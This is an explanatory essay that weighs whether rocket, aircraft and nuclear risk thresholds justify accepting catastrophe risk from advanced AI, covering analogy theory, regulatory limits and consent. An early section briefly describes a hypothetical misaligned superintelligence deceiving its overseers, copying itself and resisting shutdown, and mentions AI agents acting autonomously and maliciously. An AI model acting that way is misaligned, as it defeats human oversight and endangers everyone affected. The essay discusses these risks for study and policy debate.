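# Comparing AI risk with rockets, aircraft and nuclear technology

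## What an argument by analogy to a dangerous technology claims

Rockets, passenger aircraft, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons all carry a chance of disaster, and people keep using them. Both sides of the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compare it to these technologies. One side argues that a chance of disaster from AI can be worth taking, because engineers launch rockets knowing that some will fail and nobody calls them irrational for it. The other side asks who would board an aircraft with the odds of disaster that AI researchers quote for their own work.

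In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology asked New York Times readers whether they would board a plane with a serious risk of crashing, as Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) reported. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds before takeoff. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of likening AI's dangers to those of the nuclear age while discarding the risk thresholds established in that age.

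The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes the permissive side in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He favours going ahead with AI research "with extreme caution, but proceeding", and says he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 0.02 in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He does not argue from rockets, but anyone who does is arguing for roughly the same position, that some chance of catastrophe can be knowingly accepted for a large enough benefit.

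### Why some AI developers speak of catastrophe

Developers train a modern AI system with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system does well on the tasks they set. They do not write its behaviour line by line, as programmers do with a route planner. The trained system may pursue goals that its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. In a weak system, misalignment is mostly a nuisance that somebody notices and corrects. The larger fear concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, which nobody has built. A misaligned superintelligence might deceive the people overseeing it, copy itself and resist being shut down. Some researchers also expect the last steps towards superintelligence to go quickly, once AI systems improve other AI systems faster than people can follow.

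Much of the alarm comes from inside the companies. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, on resigning from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the rival company OpenAI the same week, wrote that without more robust alignment he expects people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently, and that most people could then die. "Doom" here also covers deliberate misuse, such as a group designing a biological weapon with an AI system's help, so the word can mean anything from mass deaths to human extinction. These people are mostly describing a future danger. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited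 in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, though the same article notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Some in the field are less pessimistic. Aaronson finds it plausible that AI will arrive as tools and services that can no more plot against people than a search bar can.

### How an analogy carries a conclusion

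An argument by analogy reasons from a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the basic pattern: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target also has that feature or one like it. Here the source is a rocket launch, a flight or a reactor, the target is advanced AI, and the further feature is that it is rational to accept a chance of disaster. Even if all the premises of such an argument are true, its conclusion can be false.

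John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for sorting such comparisons in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built on them in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that might or might not have a counterpart in the target. Rocket engineers and AI developers both build powerful machines that sometimes fail, and both expect large benefits, so those points belong to the positive analogy. The scale of the loss belongs to the negative analogy, because a rocket explosion kills the crew and perhaps some people below, whereas the AI catastrophe under discussion could kill everyone. Testing reveals many of a rocket's dangerous faults but might or might not reveal an AI system's, so for now this point belongs to the neutral analogy.

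Counting the entries in each column to see which is longer doesn't show whether an analogy is good. Bartha explains why with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

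Hesse required an argument by analogy to have observable similarities between the two cases, a causal link in the source case between those similarities and the feature carried over, and no known difference in essential properties. Bartha thinks the last condition is on the right track but too strict as stated, because which properties are essential depends on how the comparison is used. For example, rectangles and boxes differ fundamentally, but someone who knows that the square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter has a decent reason to guess that the cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area.

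His own account replaces Hesse's list with two requirements. First, the shared features must be clearly connected, within the source case, to the feature carried over. Second, there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning no known difference that would break this connection in the target case. So anyone who compares rockets with AI must first explain why it is reasonable to launch a rocket.

Courts reason in the same way, and one line of English and Scottish cases that Bartha's entry recounts fits the present subject rather well. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who had fallen ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The maker owed reasonable care to a person who had no chance to examine the product beforehand. A later court applied the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair had brought down a lift. Ginger beer and lifts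 have almost nothing in common, and it made no difference. But the principle did not protect a workman whom a defective crane had injured, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. That single difference decided the matter, since it bore on the reason for the duty. (An astronaut who has read the risk estimates looks a good deal like the workman. A member of the public who never agreed to AI development looks more like the person with the ginger beer.)

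How strong an analogy must be also depends on what it is used to show. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does. Susan Stebbing later found this "not unplausible" because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill dismissed it because people knew too little about the planets for a few likenesses to count. Likewise, the rocket comparison may well show that a risk from AI is not absurd to consider. Showing that a particular risk is acceptable takes a great deal more, and Mill's objection then applies strongly, because we don't know whether many features of future AI systems will match those of rockets. Kenny Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people typically argue by analogy in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger methods.

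### The permissive argument in premises

People who use the rocket comparison in conversation rarely get past its first step. Spelled out in full, the argument needs at least the following:

1. In the source case, such as a crewed rocket launch, people accept a chance of disaster.
2. They are rational to accept it.
3. They know the probability of disaster, at least roughly.
4. The benefit outweighs the risk at that probability.
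5. Advanced AI resembles the source case in these respects.

Therefore it can be rational to accept a chance of catastrophe from advanced AI, even where the catastrophe is human extinction.

People accept many risks foolishly, so the fact that they accept a risk proves little by itself. The launch is reasonable because the probability is known and the benefit is larger, and these two facts supply the connection that Bartha asks for. A critic may answer that they are not enough, since astronauts also volunteer, and a space agency that loses a crew can investigate the accident and fly again. If consent or the chance to recover is part of why the launch is reasonable, the argument must include it as a premise and show that it also holds for AI.

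Aristotle described a form of argument that goes from one case up to a general rule and then down to another case. Bartha points out that if the general rule can stand as a premise of its own, the argument no longer needs the first case. Suppose that any risk is acceptable when people know its size and the benefits outweigh it. Then one can test AI against that rule directly, and the rocket is only an illustration. The comparison is useful mainly when people trust their judgement about rockets more than they trust any rule they could write down, which is probably true of most people.

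The boarding argument has the same structure but the opposite conclusion. Its premises are that passengers would refuse to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, that they would be right to refuse, and that AI researchers quote similar odds of something worse. It concludes that the public should refuse that risk too. This argument depends just as much on the premise that the two technologies are alike. It also assumes that a probability means about the same thing from an AI researcher as from an aircraft engineer, but Axios observes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Anyone who cites the odds as a reason to stop cannot consistently dismiss them as guesswork when someone else cites a low estimate.

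The two conclusions are compatible, because some chance of catastrophe can be worth taking even if the chance in question is too high. Someone with Aaronson's limit of 2% could accept both conclusions and would refuse a 10% risk. The disagreement is over how large the risk is, where the estimate comes from, who bears the risk and what they get in return. The sections below examine the premises one at a time, beginning with the risks that passengers, astronauts and people living near reactors actually accept.

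### Whether to argue by analogy at all

Some critics reject such analogies altogether. In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people constantly mistake analogies about AI risk for arguments, and often intend them as arguments. He had collected comparisons of AI to alien species, octopuses, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and the sorcerer's apprentice. He objected that each one gives listeners the impression that there is a specific and credible model of how AI will behave, when no such model exists.

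Barnett also objected to how people choose their comparisons. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had relayed an analogy to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but can tear its owner's face off when grown. Barnett asked why the animal shouldn't be a golden retriever. He granted that the chimpanzee shows a well-raised creature could turn on its owner, but said it gives no reason to think that an AI system probably will. He accepted analogies that explain an unfamiliar idea. When people use past cases as evidence of how likely an outcome is, he wanted them to look for all the relevant cases, without favouring the ones that suit their side.

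Bartha notes in passing that the presentation of an analogical argument "is always partisan", because an advocate will highlight similarities and a critic will play up differences. The choice of analogy can be partisan too. A supporter of AI development compares AI to a rocket, where failure is common and the crew are volunteers, while an opponent compares it to an airliner, where passengers expect to arrive. Both are flying machines, but choosing one over the other settles a good part of the argument before anyone discusses AI itself.

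Barnett's readers answered that nobody can think about a technology that does not yet exist without comparing it to something. Extrapolating from today's AI systems is also a comparison, and may mislead more because it feels so natural. The psychology of analogy gives this reply some support. Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as a system of relations that holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike, and describes it as a quick way to move information from a familiar domain to a new one. One reader noticed that Barnett's own sketch of the future, in which AI systems are "born directly into our society", implicitly compared them to children. Barnett replied that he had offered the sketch as a picture and had said so. That is a fair defence, but in making it he also concedes that he found a picture useful.

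A better reply would have to include a test for when an analogy is good, and an exchange about a different comparison supplies one.

David Manheim argued that biological risks make a misleading analogy for AI risks. A commenter named Steve objected that differences between two things are neither strong nor weak in themselves. Steve and David are extremely similar in a conversation about cardiovascular physiology across the animal kingdom, but perhaps not at all similar in one about taste in films. Suppose someone cites COVID-19 to show that governments may underinvest in protection even after a disaster has warned them. That claim is about governments, so the difference between a virus and a computer program doesn't undermine it. A difference counts against an analogy when it invalidates the point somebody is making with it, which is what Bartha calls a critical disanalogy.

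Manheim agreed that ideal reasoners would separate the similarities from the differences, but said that actual people do not. Both points seem right. A careful reader can use Steve's test to judge the rocket comparison, and Manheim's observation explains why the one-line version persuades people who have never applied the test.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she defends the comparison. She accepts the differences that critics point out: AI is a general-purpose technology while a nuclear weapon is a narrow one, AI is hard to detect, private actors do much of the research, and experts disagree about the risks. But she finds that much of this literature does not depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear technology. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry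 between states, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Researchers can also learn from discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

That defence covers only part of the rocket argument. Hatz distinguishes these looser uses from the direct transfer of a policy, which requires close similarity. Someone who argues that rocket launches are worth the risk, and that AI therefore is too, is applying a judgement about rockets to AI. That judgement holds for AI only if the reasons behind it do.

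## How much risk aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power accept, and from whom

The permissive argument starts from the fact that people accept a chance of disaster when they fly, launch crews into space and live near reactors. Regulators have put numbers on the chance they will allow, and these differ enormously between industries. Even within a single rocket launch, the numbers depend on who is at risk.

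### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners partly by assessing how each possible failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the scale that manufacturers work to. A major failure, which may injure people, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous failure, which may kill a few people, should occur no more than about once in 10 million hours. A catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft and kills several people or more, should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. The designer must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

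British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. They began with the accident record, which showed roughly one severe accident per million flight hours. They guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, and so decided that all such faults together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check that total turned out to be impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

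1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The result applies to one kind of failure out of perhaps a hundred, though people often quote it as if it were a passenger's chance of dying. The calculation leaves out mistakes by pilots and mechanics because the FAA does not think anyone can usefully put numbers on them. The FAA explicitly says that its values are not goals for the accident rate, and it will not pass a design on the number alone if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The fairer figure to compare with other technologies is 1 in 10 million per hour, because it covers all of an aircraft's systems together.

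### Rocket launches

Anyone who launches a rocket under a US licence must first show that the launch is safe enough for the people below. eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the government's online text of section 450.101 of its aviation and space rules, sets out the limits. One limit is that the expected number of casualties among the public as a whole must not exceed 0.0001 per launch. The expected number is found by multiplying each possible number of casualties by its probability and adding the results. A launch with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing ten casualties, and no other danger, would exactly meet this limit.

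Under a separate limit for individuals, no member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury from a launch. Staff at neighbouring launch sites may face ten times that risk, presumably because they chose to work there. The rule also requires the operator to have a way to abort the flight or a vehicle with a proven record if a foreseeable failure, should it occur, would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas the operator does not control.

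These limits do not cover the crew. NASA sets separate limits for astronauts on the risk of "loss of crew", which means death or permanently disabling injury to crew members. NASA allows companies that fly astronauts to the International Space Station an average risk of 1 in 270 over a 210-day mission. Within that total, the risk may be at most 1 in 1,000 during the climb to orbit and 1 in 1,000 during the return, which leaves about 1 in 590 for the months in between.

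Moon landings are far more dangerous. NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers for its Artemis programme, and in March 2026 its inspector general (NASA OIG) published a review of the risks, report IG-26-004. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives the risk thresholds for the first two landings as 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown. It puts the risk to Apollo crews at 1 in 10 and the actual risk to space shuttle crews at 1 in 70.

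### Reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a long time to set a figure for acceptable risk. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power and left regulators to define it. For two decades they relied on cautious design rules. According to Hossein Nourbakhsh's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history written for the NRC's advisory committee, nobody had a method for calculating the risk from an ordinary American reactor until 1975. Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the inquiries that followed told the commission to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be.

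In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that its risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of generating electricity. The commission uses two numerical targets to judge whether plants meet these goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. About 1 in 2,000 Americans died in an accident each year at the time, so the first target works out to roughly 1 in 2 million per year.

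The commission included the best-known figure, one accident with severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation, in a 1983 trial version of its goals but left it out of the 1986 version. In 1990 the commissioners brought it back as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations, but told their staff not to impose it on plants as a requirement. It isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because a damaged core need not kill anybody if the containment building holds. The NRC's guideline for a large release of radioactive material was 1 in a million per year. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety limits, lists core-damage figures ten times stricter than the American one for France, Russia, Finland and Canada.

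### The same risks on one scale

Risk limits are set per flight hour for airliners, per launch for bystanders, per year for reactors and per mission for astronauts. They are easy to convert to a common unit, but the choice of unit changes the comparison a good deal. The table is based on a flight of two and a half hours, as in one of the FAA's worked examples, and a ten-minute climb to orbit. The last row is an estimate, not a limit. Axios reports that Hubinger, the alignment lead at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and the row uses exactly 10%.

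| Who bears the risk | Per trip, launch, year or decade | Per hour of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger, from failures of aircraft systems | 1 in 4 million per flight | 1 in 10 million |
| Astronaut, whole space station mission | 1 in 270 per 210 days | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Astronaut, climb to orbit only | 1 in 1,000 per launch | 1 in 170 |
| Most exposed bystander at a launch | 1 in 1 million per launch | 1 in 170,000 |
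| Resident near a reactor, prompt death | about 1 in 2 million per year | about 1 in 18 billion |
| Everyone, from AI, at 10% per decade | 1 in 10 per decade | 1 in 830,000 |

An astronaut's risk limit per trip is about 15,000 times as high as an airline passenger's. Per hour, it is only about seven times as high, because most of the astronaut's 210 days pass fairly quietly in orbit, but during the climb it is 60,000 times as high. All three ratios are correct. The hourly column even makes a bystander look worse off than an astronaut, which is absurd, since the bystander's danger lasts ten minutes and the astronaut's lasts seven months.

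The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that the aviation industry reports accidents per flight, per departure and per flight hour, and thinks that time of exposure relates best to people's lives. Hourly rates are reasonable for aircraft but can mislead when applied to AI. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is about 1 in 830,000 per hour, close to the 1 in a million that the Concorde regulators took as the rate of severe accidents in the 1960s. That comparison could make the risk from AI sound ordinary even though the figures are correct, because nobody spends ten years in an aircraft without a break, whereas everyone alive would be exposed to the AI risk for the whole decade.

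Risk is best measured in the unit that matches the decision, such as per flight for a passenger, or over several years for a family deciding whether to live near a reactor. The decision is harder to identify with AI, because a company usually decides about one model at a time. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying a limit such as Aaronson's 2% to each release. Someone who accepts 2% for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and for rival companies' models. If the risks are independent, humanity is more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. Reactor risks add up in the same way, but far more slowly. A country with 100 reactors, each at the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year, should expect one core-damage accident a century.

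A limit can also apply to each person separately or to everybody together, and this choice matters even more. Both of the NRC's numerical goals protect an average individual, regardless of how many others would die in the same accident. A machine with a 1 in 2 million chance per year of killing everyone would technically meet the goal for prompt deaths. The launch rule limits total expected casualties to 0.0001, so an accident that killed eight billion people would need a probability below 1 in 80 trillion.

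Neither rule was written with extinction in mind, so neither figure should be treated as the true limit for AI. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee did propose giving somewhat more weight to one accident that kills many people than to many small accidents that kill the same number in total, but the commission's two numerical goals of 1986 contain no such weighting. Still, the estimate in the last row of the table is about 1% per year, some 20,000 times the more lenient of the two figures.

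### Voluntary and involuntary risk

During a launch, the crew and bystanders are exposed to the same rocket for the same ten minutes, so their risks can be compared directly. NASA allows the crew a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying during ascent, while the launch rule allows a person on the ground 1 in a million. Over the whole mission, an astronaut going to the space station accepts a risk about 3,700 times the bystander's limit, and one going to the Moon about 33,000 times.

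In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr described a gap of this size across society in general. His *Science* article, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, compared deaths per hour of exposure in activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electric power with estimates of what each activity was worth to people. He called a risk voluntary when people choose it themselves and involuntary when someone else, such as a government or a company, decides for them. He concluded that, for similar benefits, the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. His explanation was that people who choose an activity can judge it by their own values and stop if they dislike the results.

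Starr inferred which risks people accept from the risks they were living with. This is an obvious weakness, because a family beside a busy road may hate the traffic but be unable to afford to move. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters directly about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents generally thought that current risks were too high. So Starr's factor of 1,000 is probably best read as a description of how differently society treats the two kinds of risk, and read that way it fits the launch limits closely.

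Airline passengers choose to fly, yet regulators protect them almost as strictly as bystanders. Passengers have little choice about the details, since they cannot inspect the engines and would not know what to look for. Astronauts, by contrast, train for years on their vehicle. Choosing a risk appears to lead to a much looser limit only when the person also understands the risk and has some control over it.

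A researcher who expects a 10% chance of extinction from AI and works on it anyway has voluntarily accepted roughly the odds that Apollo astronauts accepted. People outside the laboratories are like bystanders at a launch, except that an exploding rocket endangers few of them, while the failure the researcher fears would kill them all. The limits for astronauts therefore do not justify exposing the public to similar odds. The rocket comparison has to use the risk that launch operators may impose on people on the ground, which is about 1 in a million.

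### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator that meets a limit must still reduce risk where it reasonably can. In 1949, an English court ruled on the case of a coal miner killed when part of an underground roadway fell. It held that an employer required to do everything "reasonably practicable" to prevent such deaths must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the gain in safety. British regulators later based a general system on this standard, under the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They treat a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in almost any circumstances. Below about 1 in a million, they ask for little more. Between these levels, a company may run the risk only if it has taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

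American regulators have used versions of the same idea. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed that each safety goal should have an upper limit that no plant may exceed and a lower level to aim for. A plant that met its goals would still have to make improvements costing less than $1 million per cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death prevented. The commission's 1983 trial policy was less demanding and applied the cost test mainly to plants that missed a goal. For dams, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* quotes US Bureau of Reclamation guidance that ALARP now applies at every level of risk.

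Those who want AI developers to be allowed as much risk as these industries should accept this duty as well. Suppose society agreed on a limit of 2%. A company whose next model carried a risk of 1.9% could not simply release it if a few more months of testing would cut the risk to 1%. The company might argue that the delay would let a less careful rival release a similar model first, so the total risk would not fall. That may well be true if only one company delays. The argument is much weaker if a regulator imposes the same delay on all of them, though a national regulator can do so only within its own borders.

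### The aircraft-boarding argument

In the 2023 essay by Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, half of the engineers who built the aircraft say it has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. The 10% came from a survey of AI researchers. The argument returned in September 2026 with estimates from better-known people. Axios listed Hubinger's estimate, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's of 10% to 20% and Elon Musk's of up to 20%. It also included an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is vaguer than extinction.

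By certification standards, the argument is sound and even restrained. A 10% chance per flight is 400,000 times the limit for all of an airliner's systems together. Engineers also consider such high risks unacceptable in buildings. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* cites the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper that turned out in 1978 to have about a 1 in 16 chance of collapsing in any given year. Its owners had welders strengthen the joints without debating whether the offices were worth the risk.

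Somebody who favours the rocket comparison can reply that advanced AI is a new venture, closer to Apollo than to a mature airliner. The Apollo crews accepted a risk of about 1 in 10, and there was no shortage of volunteers, so some reasonable people would board at such odds. But only the few dozen people who volunteered to fly to the Moon took that risk, while the public would be exposed to the risk from AI without having volunteered.

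The aircraft analogy makes AI look better than it is in one way, because a passenger who hears the engineers' warning at the gate can refuse to board. Harari, Harris and Raskin recognized this when they wrote that the companies were racing to put all of humanity on the plane. An extinction caused by AI would also kill people who never used it. They are more like people living under a flight path than passengers, and regulators generally give people on the ground the strictest protection.

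The argument leaves out the benefits of advanced AI. Humanity might lose much more by declining the technology than a passenger loses by skipping a trip, so those benefits still need to be weighed.

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* goes further and concludes from its figures that many people are too comfortable with chances of human extinction far above the limits that protect a single life. It also warns against demanding a numerical risk estimate from AI companies, since they could respond with "fake low probabilities". That worry is fair, because a strict limit is of little use if the company that must meet it also supplies the estimate and nobody can check it.

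### Whether AI developers have looser thresholds than the nuclear industry

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make a related charge in their 2025 paper on safety co-option, without relying on any estimate of extinction risk. They write about the use of today's AI models in military and other safety-critical systems, and regard much of the talk of extinction as speculative. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced the risk analyses of the nuclear age with vaguer methods of their own, and that this lets the companies make life-and-death decisions that should go through a democratic process.

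OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, illustrates what critics object to. As Häggström describes it, the company tested its models in four areas, including cybersecurity and help with weapons of mass destruction, and graded their capabilities in each from low to critical. These grades determined whether OpenAI could release a model, but the framework set no maximum acceptable probability that a release would kill anyone. AI companies have not stated a risk threshold in terms comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, so it is hard to establish that theirs is laxer.

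Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to who sets the threshold is stronger than their comparison of how strict it is. The NRC regulated reactors for years before it had any numerical goals, and even in 1990 the commissioners thought the calculations too uncertain for the goals to serve as licensing requirements. A company that grades capabilities because it cannot calculate probabilities is in a similar position to those early regulators. But the regulators worked for a public agency that could refuse to license a reactor, while OpenAI wrote its framework for itself and could rewrite it.

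### Consent

Häggström opens his paper with a thought experiment in which you are riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. He grants that the model might do far more good than saving five minutes, and that nobody knows the probability of disaster. But he adds that the driver at least asked his passengers, whereas Altman has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives may be at risk.

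The obvious remedy would be to ask for people's consent, as in medicine, where a doctor explains the risks of an operation and the patient may refuse. American rules for commercial spaceflight follow this model by requiring companies to tell each paying passenger in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Even astronauts can consent without being fully informed. John Young, who commanded a Moon landing in 1972, later recalled that his wife had heard of a formal analysis that put the chance of survival on future missions as low as 20%. He said NASA's deputy head never let anybody see the figures.

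The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has explained why the medical model of informed consent does not work for large projects. A patient who refuses surgery stops only their own operation. When a project affects millions of people, one person's refusal can protect that person only by stopping the project for all the others. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore give each person a veto, and because some people will object to almost anything, no dam, airport or power station could go ahead. The alternative is to proceed once most people agree. Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call this informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström).

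Häggström accepts the argument and writes that a universal veto would have halted the technological progress that has made people rich. He compares AI with proposals to cool the planet through geoengineering, which would also affect virtually everyone on Earth whether they agreed or not. But he thinks AI companies still need collective consent through democratic means. In his view, that would involve election campaigns centred on the risks of AI and voters who understand the subject. He saw neither in 2025. He thinks the companies would need this consent even if nobody feared extinction, because their success would upend the labour market and most of the rest of society.

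The older industries have long imposed risks on people who never individually agreed to them. Congress passed a law on nuclear power and gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the job of protecting the public. The NRC published draft safety goals, tried them out for two years and revised them. Someone who lives near a reactor and voted against nuclear power has still not consented to the risk, but the NRC aimed to keep that added risk so low that the person would have no special reason to worry. Launch operators also keep the risk to people on the ground very low. These limits partly substitute for individual consent, which nobody could collect from every bystander.

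By that standard, AI developers could either obtain collective consent to a substantial risk or reduce the risk until individual consent hardly matters. If estimates of 10% are anywhere near right, they can't reduce it that far for now. Efforts to obtain collective consent have barely started. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. That may lead to some kind of public decision, but it is far from an informed electorate choosing a level of risk.

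Hansson has also proposed a test that does not depend on voting. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, every driver endangers others and is endangered in return, and nearly everybody gains from being able to travel. The risks from AI would be much less mutual, because a handful of companies would endanger the rest of humanity and hardly anyone else could expose them to anything comparable. This weakens the argument AI developers might make that theirs is also such a system because new medicines and cheaper services would reach people everywhere.

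Even a perfect election would leave out some of the people at risk. A reactor's worst effects fall mostly on the region around it, so a national vote covers most of them, though not the neighbours across a border. American voters could accept a chance of extinction from AI for themselves, but they have no authority to accept it for people in India or Nigeria, and nobody can ask people who are not yet born.

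## Where failure probabilities come from in these industries and in AI

A limit of 1 in a million protects a bystander only if somebody can work out whether the rocket meets it, and the permissive argument assumes that somebody can. Engineers estimate the probability of a failure by counting how often similar machines have failed, or by calculating it from the failure rates of the parts. Both methods have produced figures that were wrong by large factors, and the managers of the space shuttle largely ignored both methods.

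### Accident records

Counting past failures works well for airliners, because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and investigators study every crash. Rockets fly far less often, and their designs change more between flights. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official 1986 report on the loss of the shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman cited a safety officer's count of solid-fuel rocket flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. The count includes the first few flights of each design, when engineers were still discovering design errors, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. He guessed that engineers might get below 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection.

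The same records therefore support at least three figures, depending on which past flights a forecaster considers similar to the next one. Forecasters call the chosen set of past cases a reference class, and choosing it takes judgement even when the counting is exact.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) recounts how NASA estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at launch, which it had to do because one was due to carry a plutonium-powered spacecraft. A contractor found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at rates between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34. The committee overseeing the contract thought those motors were too old to be a fair guide, and chose to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of the Shuttle's two boosters, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second firm reviewed the data for the Air Force, found no quantitative justification for the committee's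 figures, and put the failure rate at around 1 in 100. The committee had some reason to discount old rockets, since designs do improve, but it had no calculation to show that they had improved twentyfold or more.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

When a machine is too new or too reliable to have a useful accident record, engineers can calculate its chance of failure using probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of the system's parts along mapped chains of events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses this method alongside engineers' qualitative judgement. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) traces one of the method's main tools, the fault tree, to Bell Labs, where engineers devised it in 1962 for American ballistic missiles.

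The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong in the plant, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens next depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

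Suppose a large cooling pipe in a reactor bursts about once in 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling must then start, and it will fail if both its pumps fail, a valve sticks or there is no electricity. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Event | How to get it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The valve sticks | maintenance records | 1 in 10,000 |
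| No electricity (grid down and generator fails) | 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Emergency cooling fails for any of these reasons | add the three | 3 in 10,000 |
| The pipe bursts and emergency cooling fails | 1/1,000 × 3/10,000 | 3 in 10 million per year |

If several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, and if any one of them is enough, the analyst adds them. Adding counts double failures twice, but these are so rare that the error is tiny. Analysts can use this method to estimate the chance of an accident before one has happened, because the inputs are failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count.

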